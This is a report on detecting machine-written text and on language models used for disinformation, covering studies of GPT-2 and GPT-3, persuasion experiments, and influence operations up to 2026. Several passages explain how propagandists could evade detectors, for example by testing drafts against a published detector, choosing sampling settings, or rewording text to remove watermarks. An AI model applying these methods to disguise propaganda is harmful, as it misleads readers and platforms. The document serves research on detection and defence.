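Zellers and colleagues concluded that laboratories should release strong generators, because keeping them private would leave defenders with little recourse. Rowan Zellers gave further reasons in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He argued that Grover was not very dangerous because it still needed a lot of human direction to stay on message. He also argued that a serious adversary could afford to train something larger, since Grover had cost only about $35,000, including the data, and that researchers needed the model's parameters to study attacks and defences properly. The team published the smaller versions at once, gave the largest to more than 30 research groups that applied, and made it public in September 2019. Zellers was uneasy that his team had set the access rules by itself, and wanted the research community to agree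 on common ones.

Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also helps attackers. In their tests, a detector built on RoBERTa outperformed a GPT-2 of equal size at detection. RoBERTa fills in gaps in a text and is poorly suited to writing one, so a generator was not always the best detector of its own text.

The two results may be compatible. Zellers and colleagues gave their detectors 5,000 machine-written examples, which favors a detector that closely resembles the generator. OpenAI had the roughly two million GPT-2 texts it had published in May, enough for an unrelated model to learn the same traces. If so, defenders mainly need a large sample of a model's output, which a laboratory can publish while keeping the model private. The argument for releasing the model is stronger when adversaries fine-tune it or change its settings, because no published collection can cover every variation.

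OpenAI published its detector so that others could study it, while admitting that this would help adversaries evade it. If a detector misses 5 per cent of machine-written texts, an adversary with a copy can test drafts and post only those it misses, about one in 20. The detector will then catch none of the posts.

### Different settings, different texts

When GPT-2 sampled from its full vocabulary, the accuracy of OpenAI's word-count classifier fell from 88 per cent on the smallest version of the model to 74 per cent on the largest. The fine-tuned RoBERTa detector was still about 95 per cent accurate on the largest version, but OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew.

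The 95 per cent depended on training the detector on suitable text. OpenAI trained one RoBERTa detector on texts for which the largest GPT-2 had chosen each word from the 40 most likely. It was right 99 per cent of the time about new texts written the same way, but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when the same model sampled from its whole vocabulary. The detector had presumably learned to treat a lack of rare words as a sign of machine writing, and the new texts contained many rare words. A detector trained on nucleus-sampled text was at least 94 per cent accurate whichever setting the adversary used. Accuracy also depended on length, passing 90 per cent only at about 70 words, which is longer than many posts on social media.

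Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found the same weakness and also compared software with people. They showed passages of up to about 130 words to students who had first worked through ten examples together. Each detector was trained on text from the same setting it was tested on.

| How GPT-2 chose each word | Fine-tuned detector, % right | Students, % right |
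|---|---|---|
| From the 40 likeliest words | 88 | 64 |
| Nucleus sampling at 0.96 | 81 | 77 |
| From all words | 79 | 71 |

Choosing each word from 40 candidates prevents the strange choices that make a reader suspicious. It also makes common words appear too often, which readers don't notice but a computer can easily count. People looked for errors of meaning, such as an article that calls Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital, while the software relied on statistics. The difference between the students' last two scores is small enough to be due to chance.

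An adversary therefore faces a trade-off. The settings that best fool readers produce the text that software catches most easily, while looser settings produce text that is harder for software to catch but easier for readers to spot. The trade-off protects a website only if it runs a detector suited to the adversary's settings. Ippolito and colleagues' detector for text in which each word was chosen from the 40 most likely was right 44 per cent of the time on text chosen from all words. Untrained Mechanical Turk workers scored about 50 per cent.

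### GLTR

If people and software notice different things, a tool might combine what each notices. GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") colours each word in a text by how predictable it was. At each position, GPT-2 or a similar model ranks all the words that could have come next. GLTR marks the actual word green if it was among the ten most likely, yellow if among the top 100, red if among the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Human writing has many red and purple words. In GPT-2's story about unicorns in the Andes, no generated word was purple and very few were red.

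Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) tested GLTR on 35 students in a university course on language processing. The students judged whether five texts were machine-written, first without GLTR's colour highlighting. They then had a short tutorial and judged five more texts with the highlighting. Their accuracy rose from 54 to 72 per cent.

Three of the five texts in each round were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60 per cent, and 72 per cent is a modest gain over that. The round with colours always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The GPT-2 texts were also generated at a low temperature, which turns more of the text green. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could defeat the colours by sampling unlikely words, but noted that this would make the text less coherent and it might not fool readers.

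Ippolito and colleagues built an automatic detector from GLTR's four colour counts and found that it did little better than chance. They measured it by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more suspicious than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing. Gehrmann and colleagues had reported 0.87, but Ippolito and colleagues got between 0.52 and 0.56. They attributed the difference to the human texts, which in their test were web pages like those GPT-2 had learned from. Gehrmann and colleagues had used children's books, newspaper articles and scientific abstracts, which differ from GPT-2's output in many ways. The test with web pages is more realistic because a propagandist will imitate the writing around the post.

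### Fake reviews and fine-tuned extremists

Fine-tuning a model on a particular kind of writing makes its output more like that writing. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), Adelani, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Amazon and Yelp reviews, then gave it real reviews to continue. A second program discarded about a third of the output for having the wrong sentiment. The method needs little expertise because every part of it was publicly available, although training on the Amazon reviews took two weeks.

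They then showed 80 volunteers one real review and three fakes, and asked which was real. The volunteers chose correctly 21 to 35 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the website, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

Software did better than people, but not well. Adelani and colleagues measured each detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the threshold is set so that it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real reviews. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Grover's rate was 40.7 per cent, GLTR's was 38.5 and that of OpenAI's detector was 23.5. The best combination reached 22.5 per cent, so a website using it would miss more than one fake in five and wrongly flag more than one real review in five. The test included only 160 real reviews. Its results also contradict Solaiman and colleagues, who reported that the same research group had reached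 97 per cent accuracy using Grover on Amazon reviews, a figure that probably came from an earlier draft.

The Middlebury researchers ran a similar check on their four extremist models, using the public web version of Grover. Grover usually recognised text from ordinary GPT-2 but labelled most of the fine-tuned models' texts as human. The sample was small, and Grover had not trained on any of these models' output, which Zellers and colleagues had warned would weaken it. But a website facing a new extremist model would also have to rely on a detector that had not trained on that model's output.

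### A million posts

A detector that is usually right can still be wrong most of the times it flags a post. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1 per cent are machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the posts in each group. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human-written ones.

| | Posts | Flagged as machine-written | Not flagged |
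|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Human-written | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |

The detector flags 59,000 posts, of which people wrote 49,500, so only about one flag in six is correct. Human posts outnumber machine-written ones so heavily that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. A website that deleted every flagged post would mostly delete posts written by people. OpenAI tested its detector on equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, where 95 per cent accuracy means that about 19 flags in 20 are correct.

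Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more machine-written posts through. Middlebury's researchers found that Grover already behaved somewhat like a detector with a high threshold, missing most of the machine-written extremist texts but labelling nearly all the human ones correctly. They argued that this was still useful, because flagging even 1 or 2 per cent of the posts from one network would give experts reasonable grounds for suspicion.

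The argument depends on how close "nearly all" is to 100%. Suppose a network of accounts has 500 posts and the detector flags ten. If it wrongly flags one human post in 1,000, 500 human posts would produce half a flag on average, so ten would be strong evidence of machine-written text. If it wrongly flags one in 50, 500 human posts would produce ten flags on average. Middlebury's sample was too small to distinguish between these rates. The general idea is still sound, because evidence adds up over many posts from one source.

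Solaiman and colleagues also pointed to evidence other than the text, which websites already used to catch fake accounts. This evidence remains useful even if a model's writing becomes indistinguishable from a person's.

### Detection since 2023

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, brought machine-written text into schools and offices. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) introduced a detector trained on output from many models and described it as much better than the company's 2019 detector on text from recent systems. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, the new detector correctly flagged 26 per cent of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human ones. At those rates, on a website with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, it would correctly flag 2,600 posts and wrongly flag 89,100. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023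 because of its low accuracy.

Detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged more than half as AI-written. They rarely misclassified essays by American schoolchildren. People writing in a second language tend to use common words, as language models do.

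Probability tests had improved in the meantime. *DetectGPT*, by Eric Mitchell and colleagues, makes small changes to a text and measures how they affect its probability. The changes usually make a model's own text less probable, because the model had already picked likely words, but they can make a person's text either less or more probable. According to *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023), DetectGPT told the two apart in more than 95 per cent of cases. But the test requires probabilities from the model that wrote the text, or from a similar one, and companies often keep these private.

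Watermarking adds a deliberate trace to machine-written text, so a detector doesn't have to search for accidental ones. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023, the computer uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each choice, and slightly raises the probability of the green ones. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing 200 words will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A watermarked text might contain 150, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion texts. With 20 words the evidence is much weaker, because a person would use 15 or more green ones about one time in 50.

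Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024. The method has few false alarms, but it works only when the developer cooperates. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out, and someone using a watermarked service can have another model reword the text, so watermarks are better at catching careless students than organised propagandists. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had developed a text watermark and that rewording with another model was one of its weaknesses.

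In 2023 Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues, also at Maryland, analysed a mathematical limit on detecting machine-written text without a watermark. Any detector flags some set of texts and passes the rest. Let d be the largest difference, over all possible sets, between the chance that a model's text falls in the set and the chance that a person's does. The share of machine-written texts that a detector catches can then be at most d higher than the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. If d is 0.1 and a website tolerates false alarms on 1 per cent of human posts, no detector can catch more than 11 per cent of the machine-written ones. If a model imitated human writing perfectly, d would be zero and no detector could do better than chance.

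This does not show that detection is hopeless, because nobody knows how large d is for a real model, and d grows when the detector can examine a longer text or many posts by one author. Developers also train chatbots to be helpful and polite in a recognisable style rather than to imitate people perfectly, which gives detectors something to find. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an open one based on RoBERTa. The commercial ones did better, and the best, Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on short passages and on texts that a "humanizer" tool had reworded. This went against OpenAI's expectation in 2019 that detection would get harder as models grew. But the result applies only to the models and tools they tested, and a developer of humanizers can use Pangram to check whether a new version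 gets past it.

If a detector still caught 95 per cent of the machine-written posts but wrongly flagged only one human post in 1,000, the website with a million posts would get 9,500 correct alarms and 990 false ones. Even a correct alarm would not show that a post was propaganda, because many people now use language models to correct their grammar or translate their posts. The detector would also miss lies that a propagandist wrote by hand. Researchers at Georgetown University, who tested GPT-3 as a tool for disinformation in 2021, advised websites to look for the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to recognise machine-written text.

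## GPT-3 and disinformation: Georgetown's six tasks

The Georgetown researchers based this advice on half a year of trying to produce disinformation with GPT-3. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova were at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published their *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. OpenAI gave them free access to the model, which was not yet open to the public. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, had needed hundreds of people to interfere in the 2016 American election, and the researchers asked how much of that work a language model could do.

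To make the question testable, they divided a disinformation campaign into six tasks and judged GPT-3 on each.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to do | CSET's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a message | Write many different short posts on one theme, such as denying climate change | Excellent with little human help |
| Elaborating a story | Write a medium-length article that fits a given worldview, starting from a headline | Good, and consistent after fine-tuning |
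| Rewriting news | Give a real news report a new slant | Reasonably good, in a small study |
| Seeding a conspiracy theory | Invent messages that could start or feed a theory like QAnon | Easily matched the style, but the effect on followers is unknown |
| Dividing groups | Write messages aimed at people of a particular race or religion | Credible messages within minutes, with human help |
| Persuading | Write short arguments on two foreign-policy questions | Changed survey answers, with human help |

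The evidence behind these verdicts varies a good deal. For the elaboration task, the team gave GPT-3 headlines from *The New York Times*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* and *The Epoch Times*, a right-wing paper hostile to the Chinese government. The team's own classifier then judged which paper each article resembled. It matched GPT-3's articles from *New York Times* headlines to that paper only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. A far smaller model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, did much better. Like Middlebury's word counts, the classifier measured only resemblance.

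GPT-3 was also easier to control with extreme headlines than with neutral headlines, which produced more varied and less consistent articles. Its longer texts tended to lose focus after a few paragraphs. Its training data predated the pandemic, so it had little information about COVID-19, a serious gap for anyone using it to write propaganda in 2021.

These faults mattered less for conspiracy theories. The anonymous messages at the centre of QAnon were already vague and sometimes nonsensical, so a model that contradicts itself or invents facts can imitate them well. Vice reported that the team did not show its invented messages to the public for ethical reasons. The test therefore showed only that GPT-3 could copy the style. A new theory also has to catch on, and most presumably don't. The researchers answered that a propagandist could release many theories and see whether one spread.

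### The human-machine team

CSET's main conclusion was about what it called a human-machine team, in which a person writes the prompt, GPT-3 produces a batch of texts, and the person discards the bad ones, changes the prompt and tries again. Buchanan told Axios, for *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), that operators could try many variants of a message and see which worked. The researchers imagined a future in which a few senior managers would instruct a machine and choose among its drafts, instead of employing teams of writers as the Russian agency had. They did not think any existing system could replace the whole agency.

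The Next Web's *GPT-3's ability to 'write disinformation' is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) objected that even the short messages needed heavy selection by people, and that a person could invent a good lie faster and more cheaply than GPT-3. As with posts for an extremist forum, the saving depends on how many drafts are usable. Suppose a writer earns $10 an hour and takes two minutes to write a post, which costs 33 cents. Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-3 could write a short post for about 2 cents of computing. If the writer takes 15 seconds to check a draft, each draft costs a little over 6 cents, including computing. GPT-3 then saves money if more than about one draft in five is usable. A usable post costs about 12 cents if one draft in two is usable, and 62 cents if one in ten is.

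CSET found that GPT-3 needed little help with short posts on a single theme, so a team using it for these would probably save money. The Next Web's objection is stronger for long articles and carefully targeted messages. The Next Web also called the articles nearly useless for tricking people, but the researchers had never shown them to volunteers, so nobody knew in 2021 whether the articles would fool anyone.

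### Five messages about China

The team tested persuasion on the public with two issues, the withdrawal of American troops from Afghanistan and sanctions on China. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against each, and people chose which messages to use. *Disinformation at Scale* (Lohn and Musser, 2021), a talk for the Black Hat computer-security conference, presents examples from both sides. After survey participants read five of the messages against sanctions, the share who opposed sanctions doubled.

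Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that participants found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 per cent of the time, rising to 70 per cent when a message agreed with what they already thought. On one question, reading the messages made people 54 per cent more likely to take the side the messages argued for. This increase is relative, so it could mean a rise from 30 to 46 per cent. A doubling is also relative, and could mean a rise from 10 to 20 per cent or from 25 to 50.

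Press accounts differ on how many people took part. Dunhill gives 1,171, and others give about 1,700. The difference hardly affects the conclusion. Suppose the researchers had split the participants into three equal groups, who read arguments for sanctions, arguments against them, or nothing, and that opposition was 40 per cent among those who read the arguments against and 20 per cent among those who read nothing. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 6 points with 1,171 people and about 5 with 1,700, so chance could not explain the gap in either case.

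A bigger weakness of the survey is that it had no human-written messages for comparison. Five arguments by a competent student might have changed opinion just as much, so the result shows that GPT-3's selected messages could persuade people, but not that they gave a propagandist anything new. Participants also answered immediately after reading, without seeing opposing arguments. Some may have guessed what the researchers were testing and given the answers they thought were wanted.

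CSET called its results a "low-end estimate" of what such systems could offer, because a hostile government would have more money, more technical skill and fewer scruples. That is a reasonable judgement about the text, since the team could not fine-tune as freely as a state that owned its model, and better models were coming. It is less convincing for the effect on opinion. Outside a survey, people scroll past most messages, hear counter-arguments and forget, so the same five posts would probably have less effect on a social network than they had in the survey.

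### Why the Cornell stories had not changed minds

The Cornell researchers had found no change in people's views on immigration after they read a GPT-2 story. The model is only one of several differences between the two studies that could explain this.

Most Cornell participants had settled their opinion on immigration long before the survey. Far fewer Americans had a firm view on sanctions against China, and someone without a firm view can adopt one easily. Cornell's participants also read a different kind of text, a single imitation news report that described events without arguing for or against a wall. Georgetown's participants read five short arguments that all supported one conclusion, and then answered a question about it.

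The Cornell surveys mostly measured credibility, not persuasion. Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues point out in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that how highly people rate a message often correlates with how much it persuades them, but that improving their opinion of the message does not necessarily change their attitudes. Someone can find a report entirely believable without changing their mind about immigration.

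These explanations remain guesses, because no one tested both sets of texts on both issues. If the Georgetown team had included immigration as a third question, it could have separated the effect of the subject from the effect of the writing.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

Researchers at Georgetown and Stanford later made the missing comparison. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3 against articles that real propagandists had published. They registered their plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the best-looking analysis after seeing the data.

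The researchers began with six articles of 151 to 308 words that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each article, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all. The researchers discarded drafts only for being too short or too long.

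They then wrote a plain statement of each original article's main claim. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US-Mexico border wall, and another was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had hit civilians. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the topics and said how much they agreed with the claims. For comparison, respondents also said how much they agreed with the other four claims without reading articles on them.

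| What people had read on the topic | Agreed with the claim, % |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4 |
| The real propaganda | 47.4 |
| Any of the 18 GPT-3 articles | 43.5 |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim (16 of 18) | 45.6 |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4 |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, from better-written prompts | 52.7 |

The real articles raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's articles, which no one had screened for quality, raised it by 19.1. The effect was similar across political parties, age groups and levels of interest in the news. After a person removed the two GPT-3 articles that missed the point, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The gap was also that small when the researchers gave GPT-3 their own clear statement of the claim and corrected the grammar in the examples, as a propagandist fluent in English could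 do.

The experiment also measured the share of output a propagandist could use, which the Middlebury studies did not. Sixteen of 18 articles made the intended claim, so a curator would have to read only slightly more articles than they published.

The last row of the table is the least reliable. Goldstein and colleagues chose as "best" the article on each topic that had persuaded the most people in the same survey, so an article could win partly by luck. If about 400 people read each article, its score would vary by about 2.5 points from chance alone, and the highest of three equally good articles would score 2 points too high on average. That would account for about a third of the 6.3 points that choosing the best article appeared to add. The real propaganda had only one article per topic, so it did not have this advantage. The claim that human and machine together did better than the original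 propagandists is therefore plausible, but less well supported than the finding that GPT-3 nearly matched them.

A more basic objection is that the researchers wrote the claims themselves and told GPT-3 what they thought each article's point was. If they misread an article, GPT-3's version would fit the survey question better than the original did. To check for this, they also asked whether the articles seemed trustworthy and well written, and GPT-3's did at least as well as the originals. That was a low standard, since only 38.7 per cent of the originals' readers found them trustworthy.

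The size of the effect also needs careful interpretation, because most participants had probably never heard that Saudi Arabia might pay for a wall. People who read that it has promised to pay will often say yes when asked whether it made that promise. False claims spread this way, so the experiment is a fair test of propaganda, but it shows people accepting a new claim more than giving up an existing belief.

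### Larger experiments since GPT-3

The survey about China measured the share of people on one side of an issue, while most later studies asked for an answer on a scale from 0 to 100 and reported the average shift. A small shift in the average can produce a large relative change in the share. Suppose opinions on a policy follow a bell curve around 60, with a standard deviation of 15, and everyone below 40 counts as an opponent, which is about 9 per cent of people. If every answer moves down by 4 points, opponents become 14 per cent, an increase of more than half. "Doubled" therefore sounds more dramatic than the results of later studies, even where the underlying effects are similar.

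Willer, Voelkel and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans. According to Stanford Sociology, participants stated their support for a policy before and after reading a short message, while a control group read neutral text. Messages by GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 shifted support by roughly 2 to 4 points, about as much as messages by ordinary people. The shifts were small, but they occurred even on some policies that divided Americans along party lines.

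In two preregistered experiments, Argyle et al. (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's positions, first on immigration, where the Cornell study had found no effect, and then on schools. GPT-4 used one of four strategies, some of which tailored the argument to the person or engaged them in conversation. All four changed attitudes, but neither tailoring nor conversation did much better than a single generic message. Tailored persuasion had been one of the more worrying possibilities in the Georgetown report, which had GPT-3 adapt messages to readers' political views.

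The largest experiments have moved from short texts to conversations. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model persuaded people 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message by one, and over a third of the effect remained a month later. Tailoring the argument to the individual again added little. Developers' choices had larger effects. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular method made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The models persuaded best when they packed their answers with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

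Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, also in 2025, had models argue for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger shift than political advertisements usually produce. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around 10 points.

These studies are much stronger than the 2021 survey because they are large, they have control groups, and at least one tested whether the effect lasted. But their participants were paid to give a political argument their full attention for several minutes. An anonymous account on a social network has to win that attention first, and a better model's arguments don't do that.

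There is less evidence on falsehoods specifically. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Giovanni Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged tweets as true or false. They scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, a difference that is statistically significant but would give a propagandist little advantage. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real campaign and found that articles on a Russian-linked website were as persuasive after the site began using AI as before.

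### Going after the accounts

These results support CSET's advice to look for fake accounts. If machine-written messages persuade about as well as human ones, a website gains little by working out whether a person or a machine wrote a post. Lohn and Musser told the Black Hat audience that there was very little hope of detecting automated accounts by what they wrote, and that the best chance was to find accounts and networks that posted too much.

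Their estimate of what a large propaganda campaign would cost shows why. They assumed that the hardware to run GPT-3 cost about $50 an hour and produced a token every 50 milliseconds, so a post of 30 tokens took a second and a half. To write 1 per cent of the posts on a social network with 850 million a day, a government would need about 150 copies of the model running continuously, at some $65 million a year. A large state could afford this. But at 24 posts a day each, the campaign would also need around 350,000 accounts, and the website could close any of them. Computing has since become much cheaper, but that doesn't reduce the number of accounts needed.

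Buchanan gave Axios the same advice, partly because he expected open versions of models like GPT-3 to appear. Researchers at Huawei had already built a Chinese-language model of similar size and planned to give it away. OpenAI could not prevent misuse of such a model by monitoring its own customers. Closing fake accounts works against disinformation written by any model or by hired writers.

The advice helps less against a propagandist who runs their own news website or pays real people to post. Goldstein and colleagues also warn that a campaign that spends less on writing can spend more on fake accounts that look genuine and on websites that hide their links to a state, so fake accounts may become harder to recognise.

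## Whether the feared misuse happened, 2019 to 2026

By late 2026, people had tried using language models for every feared misuse on OpenAI's 2019 list, including fake news and phishing, and for the extremist propaganda and fake public comments that others had warned about. But very little of this happened in the first three years, and most known episodes from that time were experiments.

| Date | Model | What happened | Experiment or misuse |
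|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | GPT-2, smallest version | A student sent 1,001 comments to a US government consultation | Experiment |
| Summer 2020 | GPT-3 | A student published a blog that the model wrote | Experiment |
| Autumn 2020 | GPT-3 | A bot answered questions on Reddit for over a week | Misuse, motive unknown |
| 2021 | GPT-3 | Singapore government staff sent test phishing emails to 200 colleagues | Experiment |
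| 2020 to early 2022 | GPT-3 | Hundreds of users tried to break OpenAI's rules, some of them to send spam | Misuse |

From 2024 onwards, most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. Unlike outside investigators, the companies can read these customers' prompts, but they see only their own service and choose which cases to publish.

### Fake news and influence operations

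Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3, so he asked a doctoral student with access to run his prompts. According to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020), he supplied a headline and an introduction, picked the best of several generated articles and posted it under the name Adolos with very little editing. His first post, about feeling unproductive, reached the top of Hacker News. The blog drew 26,000 views in a week but only 60 subscribers. It is poor evidence about fake news because a self-help article can be vague without being wrong.

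The Reddit account thegentlemetre posted about once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million members. *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (The Next Web, 2020) reports that the writer Philip Winston became suspicious of its speed and style. Another user recognised the output of Philosopher AI, an app built on GPT-3, partly because the bot had left the label "Phil. AI:" in one of its posts. The app's developer confirmed this and blocked the bot. Many of the posts were harmless, but some promoted conspiracy theories. In reply to a question for people who had once been suicidal, the bot described how its parents and teachers had kept it alive, and the post drew sincere replies and 157 upvotes. *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (Cuthbertson, 2020) reports that other posts received hundreds of upvotes. The operator deceived people and took text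 from the app without permission, but the posts promoted no consistent cause.

Investigators have not publicly tied any influence operation of those years to GPT-2 or GPT-3. The best-documented early adopter of language models is DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and replaced the outlets' names with its own. From 20 September it used a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the text stopped matching other web pages and because some published articles included the model's notes to the operators. One note described the article's tone as cynical about NATO and the American government. Others included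 importance scores for articles, which the operators presumably used to choose stories.

Wack and colleagues collected the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. They chose those months as the baseline because the site had slowed down shortly before the switch, and a comparison with the slow period would have exaggerated the gain. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation. The labor saved on writing can hardly explain the rise, since copying an article already took almost no work. It seems more likely that the operators automated choosing and posting stories at the same time, or spent more on the site.

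They also report that the variety of topics almost doubled, but their figure rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent. It measures how many topics an average article mixes, so it is only indirect evidence about the range of topics across the whole site.

In the survey, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Reading either kind made people considerably more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. Partisan journalists elsewhere wrote the older articles, so the survey compared a model's rewrites with professional writing, not with what the operation's own staff could have written.

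The site's most successful story was a false one about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of Congress. The rewritten articles served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper, whereas people in 2019 had feared that the machine would write the lie itself. Morgan Wack told Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, that the results concern one campaign and may not hold for others.

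### How many people the campaigns reached

OpenAI grades many of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he became an investigator at the company. A Category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category 2 operation spreads to either more communities or more platforms, and a Category 3 operation spreads to both. An operation reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick it up, Category 5 when celebrities or politicians repeat it, and Category 6 when it leads to government action or a call for violence.

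Most campaigns have scored low. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, rose above Category 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the main X account of Newstop Africa, a fake news brand with an AI newsreader, had 172 followers. The brand's most popular video had 63,300 views, but there was no sign that anyone shared the videos or that the media cited them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that posted about American data centres without a meaningful breakout. According to CyberScoop, Meta, which can see how its users respond, found little genuine sharing of the fake news sites run by Doppelganger, a large Russian campaign that had begun to try out AI.

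A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 did a little better. It built a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ChatGPT's posts promoting it typically drew few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3. The follower counts are an upper limit on the audience, because they are easy to inflate and a follower may never read a post.

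The exception came in October 2026, when OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to a Russian operation in Latin America, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The operators ran a fake research centre through an invented woman named Mia Clark, and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation and influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they also used it to produce fake leaked documents, but that much of the centre's published material came from local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

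The most successful operation OpenAI has described therefore owed little to machine-written propaganda. Some of the evidence for its success may also be exaggerated. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) explains that the operatives used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses, and people who write such updates have reason to exaggerate.

### Volume, language and cost

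AI has changed how disinformation campaigns are run more than it has changed their results. Volume rose at DC Weekly and in Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that made its material with free tools, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The operators of Operation Overload emailed some of their own fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asked them to investigate, because even a debunking spreads the story. Producing more fakes therefore helps such a campaign whether or not anyone finds them persuasive.

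Models also removed language mistakes that used to give operators away. The people behind the Burke Institute wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of Russian in the English posts. Text they produced by other means was much worse, such as the profile of one of their channels, which posed as an American outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

The saving in labour is harder to measure. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week during the 2016 American election campaign, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week in 2023, but these were copies or rewrites, whereas the agency's staff invented characters and ran online groups. An investigator at the firm Alethea told Axios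 that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). In April 2025 Anthropic reported that one such seller had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts, including choosing when each account should comment, share or like a post. None of the content went viral.

People who misuse models also use them for routine office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows that the Chinese accounts asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms automatically, for help extracting usernames and formatting spreadsheets, and for polished reports on their own work.

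### Spam and phishing

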